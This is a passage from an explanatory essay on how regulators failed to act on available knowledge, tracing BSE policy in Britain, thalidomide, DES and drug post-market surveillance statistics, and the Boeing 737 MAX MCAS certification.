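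The committee did not ask for controls on infected cattle that still looked healthy, although their tissues would also carry the disease. Nobody could identify these cattle, so slaughterhouses would have had to discard the brains of all cattle. "We felt it was a no-goer," Southwood said in 1996, because the ministry already thought the committee's proposals "pretty revolutionary". The committee may have been right about the politics, but ministers presented its advice to the public as purely scientific. Readers could not tell that it had left out a safety measure for political reasons, except for one clue in its report of February 1989, where it advised makers of baby food to avoid cattle offal but recommended no such rule for adults.

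The government finally banned brains, spinal cords and some other offal from human food in November 1989. By then, one of its expert advisers had told officials in confidence that private consultancy work for the pet-food industry had led the adviser to recommend removing such offal from pet food. Pet-food and meat companies had also told the ministry that they would stop using it, and ministers did not want to be upstaged. By one estimate, between mid-1988 and the end of 1989 people ate 30,000 infected cattle that were at least halfway through the incubation period.

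Even then, the ministry chose which tissues to ban partly because they were easy to remove and worth little. It left out lymph nodes, which were almost certainly highly infectious but impractical to cut out, and liver, which probably carried less infection and was valuable.

### Looking for evidence of harm

In May 1990 the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee, the government's permanent advisers on these diseases, told policymakers that they could not justify saying categorically that there was no risk to humans. On 7 June the agriculture minister nevertheless assured MPs that beef was "perfectly safe" and that science had clearly shown it. The government's only evidence was that there were no known human cases.

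How much such an absence is worth depends on how likely anyone would have been to find the harm if it existed. Let p be the probability of harm before anyone looks, and s the chance that the studies done so far would have detected a real harm. If they find nothing, and assuming they never raise false alarms, the probability becomes:

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

Suppose the probability of harm is 10% before any studies are done. If the studies had a 90% chance of detecting the harm, finding nothing lowers that probability to about 1%. If they had only a 5% chance, it is still about 9.5%. These figures are invented, but in 1990 the real chance of detection must have been very low, because human diseases of this family can take decades to produce symptoms. A person who caught one from beef in 1985 would probably still have looked healthy in 1990.

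The ministry was slow to test its assumptions about BSE. Its rule on offal exempted calves under six months old, which made sense only if cows did not pass BSE to their calves. Vets already knew that ewes pass scrapie to lambs, yet the ministry did not fund research on the question in cattle until 1989. That research eventually showed that cows did pass BSE to their calves. The ministry's favourite theory was that BSE came from scrapie, and the obvious test was to feed scrapie-infected material to cattle and see whether they developed BSE. Nobody began doing this until 1996. The European Environment Agency's editors call this a classic case of mistaking "no evidence of harm" for "evidence of no harm".

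Some of the delay was unavoidable because BSE takes years to develop. A feeding experiment begun in 1987 might not have given a clear answer until well into the 1990s. But a random survey of brains from slaughterhouses would have been fairly cheap and much quicker, and would have shown roughly how many infected animals people were eating. The ministry ran its first such survey in 1999, and only on cattle already barred from human food. After reporting became compulsory in mid-1988, the ministry also owned every infected brain, and it was reluctant to give samples to senior American scientists.

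From 1990 vets found that domestic cats were catching BSE through food. Cats do not catch scrapie, so this was strong evidence that BSE could infect species that scrapie could not. The government made one good decision that year, when it set up a national unit in Edinburgh to watch for unusual cases of CJD. The Independent's *Politicians said it was safe, but the slides proved them wrong* describes a meeting on 8 March 1996 at which James Ironside, one of the unit's pathologists, showed the advisory committee slides of brains with a pattern of damage that nobody had seen before. On 20 March ministers announced that BSE was the most likely explanation for ten cases of CJD in unusually young patients.

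### Rules that slaughterhouses and feed mills did not follow

The offal ban protected people only if slaughterhouse workers cut out the right tissues. Inspectors who made unannounced visits in 1995 found about 48% of slaughterhouses breaking the rules. A representative of the enforcement staff later said the staff had got the message that there probably wasn't a problem, and that the rules might be "a bit of window dressing". The government's reassurances to shoppers had therefore weakened the ban, one of the measures meant to justify those reassurances.

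Enforcement staff also knew things that the people writing the rules did not. In February 1990 the Institute of Environmental Health Officers told the ministry that slaughterhouses could not remove brains by any existing method without contaminating the meat on the head. It suggested simply taking the meat off before splitting the skull. Ministers had qualms about the existing practice, but civil servants persuaded them to leave it alone. One senior official argued that a new rule would lead to demands for action on spinal cords, and then on nerves and lymph nodes, which nobody could remove. The ministry had received and understood the information, so better communication would not have helped.

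The 1988 feed ban still allowed pigs and poultry to eat the suspect protein, because they were the rendering industry's main market, and for about six years it kept getting into cattle feed. Some of this was deliberate. *BSE* (Driver, 2000) reports the official inquiry's finding that feed companies flouted the rules and that thousands more cattle became infected as a result. Lord Phillips, the judge who led the inquiry, thought the biggest factor in the spread was the failure to realise how small an infectious dose could be. In later experiments, a gram of infected brain was enough to give a calf BSE.

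Southwood claimed in 1998 that if the government had enforced the feed ban rigorously, BSE would have disappeared from British cattle before the first human case. He may be right, but stricter enforcement would not have saved people who had already eaten infected beef. In March 1996 the advisory committee thought the ten patients had most likely caught the disease before the offal ban of 1989.

### American action on scrapie

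In the mid-1970s the US Department of Agriculture decided that the carcasses of sheep and goats with scrapie, or exposed to it, should not go into food for people or animals. It wanted to stop scrapie spreading between flocks and was also worried about a possible link with CJD. British officials could have read the same research but took no similar action.

The comparison is slightly unfair to Britain, where scrapie was much more common and a similar rule would have cost more. Such a rule would have prevented BSE only if the disease came from sheep. But the comparison shows that a government could take the possible link with CJD seriously, without proof, a decade before BSE appeared. Britain had another chance in 1979, when a royal commission recommended minimum processing standards for rendering plants because of the danger of recycling disease through feed. The incoming Conservative government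 dropped the idea as unnecessary and too restrictive. Nobody knows how much difference the standards would have made.

The EEA's editors are right to list BSE among their examples of societal ignorance, because nobody knew where it came from, how small a dose could transmit it or whether people could catch it. But the American precedent, the problem with head meat and the medical view of the analogy with CJD were all available outside the agriculture ministry. In 1987, however, the ministry knew more about BSE than anyone else, and the health department was ignorant of it. A division between departments can keep knowledge from a regulator even when another part of the same government has it.

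### The Phillips Inquiry on hindsight

The government set up the BSE Inquiry in January 1998 and told it to judge the response by "the state of knowledge at the time". The inquiry took evidence from more than 600 witnesses and reported in October 2000. By then, more than 80 people were dead or thought to be dying, according to the *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000).

The inquiry tried to exclude hindsight, and its findings were fairly lenient. It concluded that most of those responsible for the response deserved credit, that the government had not lied, and that its measures were sensible although often late and poorly enforced. It mainly criticised the culture of reassurance, an approach "whose object was sedation". Officials had taken precautions without believing in the danger. The Independent quotes the report as saying, "In their heart of hearts they felt that it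 would never happen." The inquiry also recommended that advisory committees not water down their assessments for fear of alarming the public, and stated that "uncertainty can justify action".

Van Zwanenberg and Millstone think the inquiry was too kind to the ministry. They cannot reconcile the inquiry's evidence with its conclusion that the ministry did not favour producers over consumers. Their case is stronger for the period up to mid-1988, because MacGregor's recorded reasons for leaving sick cattle in the food supply were about spending and exports. Officials could have been sincere even if this interpretation is right. An official who believed that BSE could not hurt people would have seen the beef trade as the main thing at risk, and working in a ministry that existed partly to promote that trade would have made the belief easier to hold.

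### Did the Food Standards Agency remove the causes?

The Food Standards Agency opened in April 2000 and answers to Parliament through health ministers. This ended the agriculture ministry's double role in food safety. Some evidence from other countries suggests that such a separation helps. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone report that countries where one institution both sponsored the industry and protected consumers, such as Ireland, generally took fewer precautions against BSE than countries that divided the work, such as Austria. But Ireland had far more beef exports to lose, which could explain part of the difference.

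The new agency did less to address the 17 months of silence, because responsibility for diseases in live animals stayed with the agriculture ministry and later its successor. In 2004 British agencies for human and animal health addressed the problem more directly by setting up a joint group that meets regularly to assess new infections. The new agency also did not guarantee that other officials would learn from BSE. In 2001 Malcolm Ferguson-Smith, a member of the inquiry, said that the team handling that year's foot-and-mouth epidemic in livestock had overlooked the inquiry's recommendations, and that the report risked becoming a "£26m doorstop", according to the trade news site Just Food.

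Separating departments also creates new gaps between them. In 2010 the government moved responsibility for food composition in England from the agency to the environment department, but left food safety with the agency. In January 2013 Ireland's food authority announced that it had found horse meat in beef burgers, including some on sale in British supermarkets. British authorities had not been testing for it. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending, later found that this split had caused confusion about who was in charge.

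## Medicines: harms found after licensing

Medicines regulators expect a new drug to have harms that its trials missed. They try not to conclude that it is safe because no harm has been seen, as British ministers concluded about beef when there were no human cases of BSE. They therefore license the drug on the evidence available and then collect reports from the people who take it. The organised collection of evidence about harm once a product is in use is called post-market surveillance, and governments built much of it in response to thalidomide.

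### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal synthesised thalidomide in 1954 and sold it as a sedative from the late 1950s. Toxicologists at the time commonly tested a new drug by giving mice increasing doses until half died. According to The Conversation's *Remind me again, what is thalidomide*, thalidomide did not harm mice even at 5,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, which would be 300 grams for a 60-kilogram adult. Barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills, could kill in overdose, so thalidomide looked like an advance.

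*The History of Thalidomide* reports that the tests of thalidomide were superficial and that nobody gave the drug to pregnant animals before doctors gave it to patients. Yet *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil* records that Grünenthal's leaflets had recommended it for pregnant women as early as 1956. Embryologists had already produced birth defects in laboratory animals with several chemicals. An embryologist who knew that pregnant women would take thalidomide might well have proposed testing it on pregnant animals.

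Such a test could still have missed the harm. Mice are less sensitive to thalidomide than rabbits or monkeys, and scientists learned of such differences between species only through the disaster (Vargesson, 2015, *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*). The drug damages a human embryo only between about day 20 and day 36 after fertilisation, so a woman who took it later in pregnancy could have a healthy child, which would seem to confirm that the drug was safe.

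Individual doctors noticed the harm from thalidomide. In 1960 two German doctors described a new type of malformation, in which the long bones of the limbs were missing or very short. By 1961 paediatricians in many places were seeing more of it. *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie* (Lenz and Knapp, 1962) reported that it affected 0.17% of newborns in Hamburg, or about one in 590, while other malformations had not increased. Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician, had been visiting affected families for months without finding a cause. Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide* describes his visit on 11 November 1961 to the parents of a girl born without arms. The mother mentioned taking Contergan, Grünenthal's brand of thalidomide, and Lenz then asked other families about it. William McBride, a doctor in Australia, made the same connection independently. The drug was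 withdrawn in Germany and Britain in November 1961 and in most other countries by the end of 1962, but it had already harmed more than 10,000 children.

Doctors noticed thalidomide's harm because the defects it caused were obvious at birth and otherwise extremely rare. If the drug had only somewhat raised the rate of a common heart defect, no paediatrician would have had a reason to visit families in search of a cause.

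The United States largely avoided thalidomide's harms. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after submitting its safety data unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found the drug unsafe, according to the National Academies' *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007). Frances Kelsey, the FDA physician handling thalidomide's application, kept delaying it because she had seen reports of nerve damage in adult patients and was also worried about effects in pregnancy. The nerve damage showed that the drug was more harmful than its maker claimed, though not that it caused birth defects. The European Environment Agency's editors suggest treating one harmful property as a possible sign of others that are harder to see. They add that the absence of early effects does not rule out later ones.

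### DES and the patients' daughters

Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic oestrogen that doctors prescribed from the 1940s to prevent miscarriage. In 1953 doctors in Chicago reported a trial in which they gave DES or a placebo to about 1,600 pregnant women. They found that DES did not prevent miscarriage, but many doctors kept prescribing it.

In 1971 Arthur Herbst and two colleagues in Boston investigated eight patients aged 15 to 22 with a vaginal cancer that hardly ever occurs in young women. Seven of the patients' mothers had taken DES while pregnant, compared with none of the mothers of 32 similar women without the cancer. The European Environment Agency's editors say these effects on the next generation came as a complete surprise.

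No trial of ordinary length could have shown this harm. Later studies put the chance of the cancer at about one in 1,000 exposed daughters. The 800 or so women who took DES in the Chicago trial would have had about 400 daughters, so the expected number of cases among them was 0.4. Even if the doctors had followed every girl for twenty years, they would most likely have found no cases.

### What a trial with no cases can rule out

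Suppose that a drug causes some harm in a proportion p of patients. The chance that a trial of n patients contains no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none, statisticians set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to p = 3/n, which is the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval. The approximation works well for more than about 30 patients. The statistician James Hanley popularised the rule in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), because some surgeons were reporting operations with no deaths or complications.

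| Patients in the trial, with no cases | Highest rate still plausible (3/n) | Chance of missing a harm of 1 in 1,000 | Chance of missing a harm of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 33 | 90% | 99% |
| 1,500 | 1 in 500 | 22% | 86% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 74% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | almost nil | 5% |

A trial of 3,000 patients with no cases of a particular harm is still compatible with any rate up to 1 in 1,000. Many drugs reach the market with less evidence than that. ICH, a body in which regulators and drug companies agree common standards, published *Population Exposure* (1995) for drugs that people take for months or years to treat conditions that are not life-threatening. Under this guideline, about 1,500 people should normally have taken such a drug before approval, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year. The guideline explicitly does not require trials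 to characterise harms rarer than about 1 in 1,000. If five million people later take the drug, a harm that occurs in 1 in 10,000 users will affect about 500 of them.

The rule is also easy to misuse. Hanley's wording, as Eypasch and colleagues quote it, refers to "the event about which we are concerned", which assumes that the researchers have an event in mind and would notice it. Suppose they record only a fraction s of the cases that occur. The trial then limits the rate of recorded cases, ps, to 3/n, and the limit on the real rate becomes:

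p ≤ 3/(ns)

If doctors record only one in ten cases of a harm, a trial of 3,000 patients with no recorded cases is still consistent with the harm affecting up to 1 patient in 100. If they never record it, s is zero and the trial sets no limit at all. The number n must include only people in whom the harm could have appeared. A trial of thalidomide in 3,000 adults would have provided no information about birth defects unless some of them were in the third to sixth week of pregnancy and someone examined the babies.

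### From a report to a warning

Surveillance usually starts with spontaneous reports, which doctors, patients and companies send when they suspect that a medicine has done harm. Britain has collected them since 1964. The European Medicines Agency's *Reporting suspected side effects* (2026) encourages people to report any suspected side effect they experience, even if it is unclear whether the medicine caused it. Unlike safety tests, these reports can describe harms that no official has thought of.

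The FDA used to handle about six million reports a year on all the products it regulates, spread across seven databases. In 2026 it began merging them into one, and its commissioner, Marty Makary, said in the FDA's announcement that the old systems had created "blind spots". The agency could therefore be ignorant, as an institution, of some reports it already held.

Nobody can read six million reports for patterns, so analysts use software to look for combinations of drug and harm that turn up unusually often. The method is called disproportionality analysis. In this invented example, the database holds 201,000 reports, of which 1,000 concern drug X:

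| | Liver failure | All other events | Total reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 199,000 | 200,000 |

Liver failure makes up 3% of the reports on drug X and 0.5% of the reports on other drugs. Dividing one by the other gives the proportional reporting ratio:

(30/1,000) ÷ (1,000/200,000) = 6

If drug X resembled the others, analysts would expect about five reports of liver failure instead of 30. They often treat a ratio of at least 2 as a signal, provided there are at least three reports and a statistical test makes chance an unlikely explanation. In *Real-World Data Mining for Signal Detection of Antipsychotics-Associated Adverse Events*, a Korean study, memory disturbance had a ratio of nearly 56 but did not qualify because there were only two reports. Weight gain qualified with a ratio of 2.7 because there were 77 reports.

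Analysts compare the share of a drug's reports that describe a particular harm with the same share for other drugs, because they rarely know how many people took a drug or how many cases went unreported. If doctors report one in twenty cases of every harm, the ratio of the two shares stays the same. But the ratio doesn't measure how dangerous a drug is, and reports of other harms can distort it. Suppose drug X also causes nausea, and doctors send in 5,000 reports of that. Liver failure now makes up 30 of 6,000 reports, or 0.5%, instead of 30 of 1,000, or 3%. The ratio falls from 6 to 1, although the number of patients with liver failure hasn't changed.

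The software also depends on categories, because staff code each report with standard medical terms before anyone counts it. A new syndrome may have no term, so staff could easily code its cases under several existing ones.

Most signals do not lead to a warning. In *Mining the FAERS database reveals new safety signals for 120 mg denosumab*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 294 signals in 10,963 reports on a single drug in the FDA's database. Some reflect the disease the patients already had. By law, the FDA screens this database every two weeks and publishes a list of possible new harms every quarter. In *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, it warns that a drug's presence on the list does not mean the drug causes the harm.

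To find out whether a drug causes a harm, researchers need to know the rate of that harm and have something to compare it with. One source is a registry, which records everyone with a certain condition or everyone who takes a certain drug, whether or not anybody suspects a problem. Brazil has monitored birth defects to look for new cases of thalidomide damage, because doctors there prescribe the drug for complications of leprosy and some patients share their pills.

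Regulators can also make a company run a follow-up study, and often do. Of 110 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2012, 97 came with at least one compulsory study, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. The design of these studies matters more than their number. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* covers 24 studies, none of which had a comparison group, so they could not separate a drug's effects from illnesses that patients would have had anyway. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study that avoided this problem. The plan was to follow 1,250 patients who inhaled a painkiller, enough to put an upper limit of 2.4 per 1,000 on the rate of liver damage if no cases appeared. But about 16 cases were expected whatever the drug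 did, so the study also included patients who had not taken it.

If the evidence of harm withstands scrutiny, the regulator can change the drug's label, restrict who may take it, or withdraw it. In the United States, the strongest label change is a boxed warning, printed in a frame at the top. Thalidomide is again used to treat multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and complications of leprosy, under schemes that check that patients are not pregnant.

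### How many drugs turn out to have new harms

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, until February 2017. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings and FDA public safety communications, but not ordinary label changes. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of the drugs (32%) had at least one such event, and the median time from approval to the first was 4.2 years. There were 123 events in total, including 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and three withdrawals.

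Events were about twice as common for drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on less complete evidence, and for drugs it approved close to a legal deadline. But they were less than half as common for drugs it reviewed in under 200 days as for the rest, perhaps because those were the straightforward ones, so it is unclear whether haste is to blame.

*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) found a lower rate. It counted the same three kinds of event for 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019 and found them for 130, or 23%. The rate is lower partly because the newest drugs had been on sale for only about five years when the study ended. The study mainly tested whether a 2007 law that strengthened the FDA's powers had made a difference. The share of drugs with an event in their first five years fell from 20.7% before the law to 14.4% after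 it, though this could be due to chance. Among the drugs that had such an event, the median time to the first one fell from 3.1 years to 1.8, which is probably not due to chance. The law may have helped, but the study could not rule out the effect of other changes over the same period.

The share is much higher when researchers also count ordinary warnings. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) found some safety action for 36 of 52 cancer drugs, after a median of 2.2 years. Only six of the drugs received a new boxed warning. The FDA had required companies to include safety analyses in their follow-up studies of 13 drugs, and 12 of these had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. The analyses may have uncovered more harms, or the FDA may have required them for drugs it was already worried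 about.

None of these counts separates harms that nobody had thought of from suspected harms that turned out to be worse than expected. Japanese safety plans make this distinction easier to draw, because companies must list both a drug's identified harms and its potential ones. *Longitudinal Descriptive Analysis of Dynamic Changes in Safety Concerns* follows 38 such plans for eight years after approval. The plans began with 155 identified harms and gained 43. Of those 43, 14 had been listed as potential harms and 29 had not been listed at all.

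By this measure, two-thirds of the newly identified harms had been missing from the list, as groundwater contamination was for MTBE. That probably overstates the ignorance, because most of the additions to the plans were for drugs approved for further uses, and a specialist may have suspected some of these harms even if the company did not list them. American data on antibody drugs also suggest less ignorance. In *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies*, only five of 19 new boxed warnings came without an earlier, milder warning about the same harm.

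Even so, the FDA may have been right to approve a drug that later gains a warning. The National Academies call the discovery of new harms after approval part of a drug's normal history. Most of these drugs stayed on sale because doctors still thought they were worth using.

### Under-reporting, Vioxx and common illness

Most people who feel unwell after taking a medicine do not report it. The official reporting system recorded 76 adverse events during an entire campaign to give whole communities in southern Mozambique a malaria drug. When researchers surveyed just 569 people who had taken the drug, 150 said they had suffered at least one adverse event, according to *Implementation, coverage and impact of a programmatic mass drug administration campaign*. Most of the complaints were mild, such as dizziness, and people probably report serious harm more often. But nobody reports a harm they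 do not connect with the drug, and a doctor treating a 20-year-old for cancer would not normally ask what medicines her mother took while pregnant.

A regulator can also be slow to act on good evidence. The American company Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. In a trial of about 8,000 patients the following year, those on Vioxx had roughly four times as many heart attacks as those on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The trial could not rule this out because it had no placebo group, as doctors thought it unethical to leave patients with painful arthritis untreated. The FDA and Merck did not settle on a new label until April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a trial against a placebo confirmed the danger.

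From 2000, heart attacks were a known possible harm of Vioxx, and more spontaneous reports would not have settled the argument. The label change was delayed partly because the FDA could not order a company to make one and had to negotiate. The 2007 law gave the FDA that power and set deadlines for the talks. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* quotes the researchers as saying that this could explain why the FDA has since acted sooner.

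The harm from Vioxx was also hard to detect because heart attacks are common among people old enough to have arthritis. A doctor whose patient had one would rarely have suspected a painkiller. Suppose that 1% of patients would have a heart attack during a trial anyway, and that a drug raises this to 1.5%, which is five extra patients in every 1,000. Researchers would need about 7,700 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the drug instead gave five in every 1,000 patients a disease that never occurs without it, a single group of 600 would give researchers a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

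Researchers can look for such increases by comparing the medical records of large numbers of people who did and did not take a drug, and the 2007 law required the FDA to build a system for doing this. These comparisons can reveal a small rise in heart attacks that no individual doctor would notice. But analysts usually have to choose in advance which illness to compare, so a harm nobody has thought of may still go unrecognised until someone like Lenz notices something unusual.

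## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Medicines regulators depend on doctors and patients to notice and report harms. Civil aviation authorities go further by investigating accidents independently, protecting people who report their own mistakes, and sharing what they learn across the world. These are parts of a learning culture, the habits and rules that lead an organisation to look for evidence of its own errors and change what it does. Aviation is therefore where a learning culture should be most likely to prevent institutional ignorance, yet it failed to do so with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two almost new 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight software repeatedly forced their noses down. Boeing engineers had raised the software's main weaknesses more than two years earlier, but the officials who certified the aircraft had not heard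 about them.

### How aviation learns from accidents

Under international rules that date from 1951, the country where an airliner crashes investigates the accident to prevent future ones, not to assign blame. Investigators from the country that designed the aircraft can take part. In the United States the investigator is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is separate from the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The NTSB can recommend changes to the FAA's rules but does not write them, so it can criticise the rules without criticising its own work.

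Confidential reporting grew out of a case of institutional ignorance. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

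In 1976 the FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which cannot punish anyone and removes the senders' names before sharing the contents. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an accidental breach of the rules if the person reported it within ten days. NASA has received about two million reports.

Flying has become far safer. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and a colleague calculated in 2024 that about one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. This is a 39-fold improvement, even though the later period includes both MAX crashes. Better engines and navigation explain part of it, but accidents also led to some of the technical progress. For example, the FAA made ground-proximity alarms compulsory after the TWA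 crash.

### What MCAS did

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. The MAX was a new version with larger, more efficient engines, meant to compete with the Airbus A320neo. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous version to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each aircraft if the FAA required such training, and Southwest had ordered 200.

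The new engines changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. In certain steep manoeuvres, the MAX's nose tended to rise more easily than FAA handling rules allowed. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail.

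The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces how the MCAS software changed. At first, MCAS acted only at high speed when both the angle of attack and the force of the manoeuvre were unusually high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

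The extension removed a safeguard, the requirement that MCAS also detect a forceful manoeuvre before activating. A false angle-of-attack reading alone could now set it off in gentle flight. The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Pilots could bring the nose back up with switches on the control column, but MCAS would then reset and push it down again. It did so more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018.

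Boeing had already fitted a safer version of MCAS to a military refuelling tanker. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could override it by pulling back on the column.

Dutch investigators had also published a warning about relying on a single sensor. In 2009 a Turkish Airlines 737 crashed near Amsterdam, killing nine people, after one faulty altimeter led the automatic throttle to cut the engines' power. Boeing and the FAA had access to the report, but neither drew a general rule from it that would have kept MCAS from relying on one sensor.

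### How Boeing rated the hazard

Aircraft engineers classify each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the worse the effect, the rarer the failure must be. The usual limits are one in 100,000 flight hours for a major failure, one in 10 million for a hazardous one and one in a billion for a catastrophic one. The design must also prevent any single fault from causing a catastrophe. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as major in normal flight and hazardous in more extreme conditions. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out MCAS's reliance on one sensor.

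The FAA commissioned an international inquiry after the crashes, with members from nine foreign authorities. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) questions how Boeing met the limit for the hazardous case. Boeing's analysts assumed a probability of one in 1,000 that the aircraft would be in those extreme conditions, and multiplied it by the probability that the system would fail:

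10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷

The system could therefore fail once in 10,000 hours and still meet a limit of one in 10 million. The reviewers thought the figure of one in 1,000, which came from guidance on choosing flight tests, was never meant for this purpose.

Boeing's ratings also assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would move about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which a pilot could overcome. In about nine seconds it would move the full 2.5 degrees. Under the original limit of 0.6 degrees, it would have stopped after about two seconds, however slowly the pilot reacted. The redesign had made the pilot's reaction time far more important, but Boeing did not repeat its analysis of single and multiple failures.

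The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, which allowed one second to notice a fault and three to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting these figures. The three-second allowance goes back at least to 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A test pilot also knows which fault is coming, but the Lion Air crew faced an unexpected one amid several alarms. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer reaction times, even for faults they expected.

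In a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018. The same document gives a typical reaction time of about four seconds, so the slow response may have been unusual. Even rare slow responses matter, however, because a catastrophic failure must happen less than once in a billion hours. If one crew in 100 were too slow, false activations would have to happen less than once in 10 million hours to meet that limit, which is 100 times stricter than the limit for a major failure.

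Unlike the groundwater damage from MTBE, an unwanted activation of MCAS was on the list of possible harms. Boeing underestimated the damage because it relied on an assumption that its own simulator tests had given it reason to doubt.

### What the FAA was told

In June 2013 Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". They agreed to use the name MCAS internally but to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. On 30 March 2016, about three hours after managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about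 it.

Boeing told the committee that it had informed the FAA of the wider operating range many times. This seems to be partly true. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* quotes a government finding that FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, while key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not. Like the British government during the BSE epidemic, the FAA had information in one office that another office needed.

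Other information never reached the FAA. The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS* describes a Boeing analysis that rated the failure of an angle-of-attack sensor as potentially catastrophic but acceptable because it was so unlikely. Boeing treated the analysis as an internal document and did not submit it. The FAA also received only a summary of the hazard assessment, without the details behind its assumptions.

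Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republicans on the committee called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the international reviewers broadly agree with it on this point. They concluded that information about MCAS had gone to "disconnected groups" within the FAA, which made its significance hard to recognise. The FAA and Boeing had written 88 papers on particular certification issues for the MAX, but none on MCAS. The reviewers believe such a paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' main control over the nose.

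The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had both followed the established certification process, yet the FAA had a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS.

### Delegation to Boeing's employees

American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency, including employees of the company seeking approval. The Boeing organisation that did this work had about 1,500 staff, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It initially kept approval of the safety analyses covering MCAS, but delegated that to Boeing as well in the last few months before it certified the aircraft in March 2017.

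At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the ten-second simulator result, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In December 2015 one representative asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 an adviser to the representatives asked what would happen if the sensor gave a false reading, and a colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. That month another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it wasn't, except that a pilot fighting the system could end up with the stabiliser badly out of position, which happened in both crashes.

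Specialists had raised the problem, so knowledge of the danger was more clearly available than it had been for MTBE. Their warnings did not reach the FAA, partly because of Boeing's procedures. A representative with a concern first had to try to resolve it within Boeing, and had to submit a summary of any technical conversation with the FAA. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they perceived undue pressure.

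The confidential reporting system did little to fill this gap. It is designed mainly for pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance workers, and receives most of its reports once an aircraft is in service. The people who understood MCAS were designers, for whom the system was not mainly intended, and pilots could hardly report a danger in software they did not know existed.

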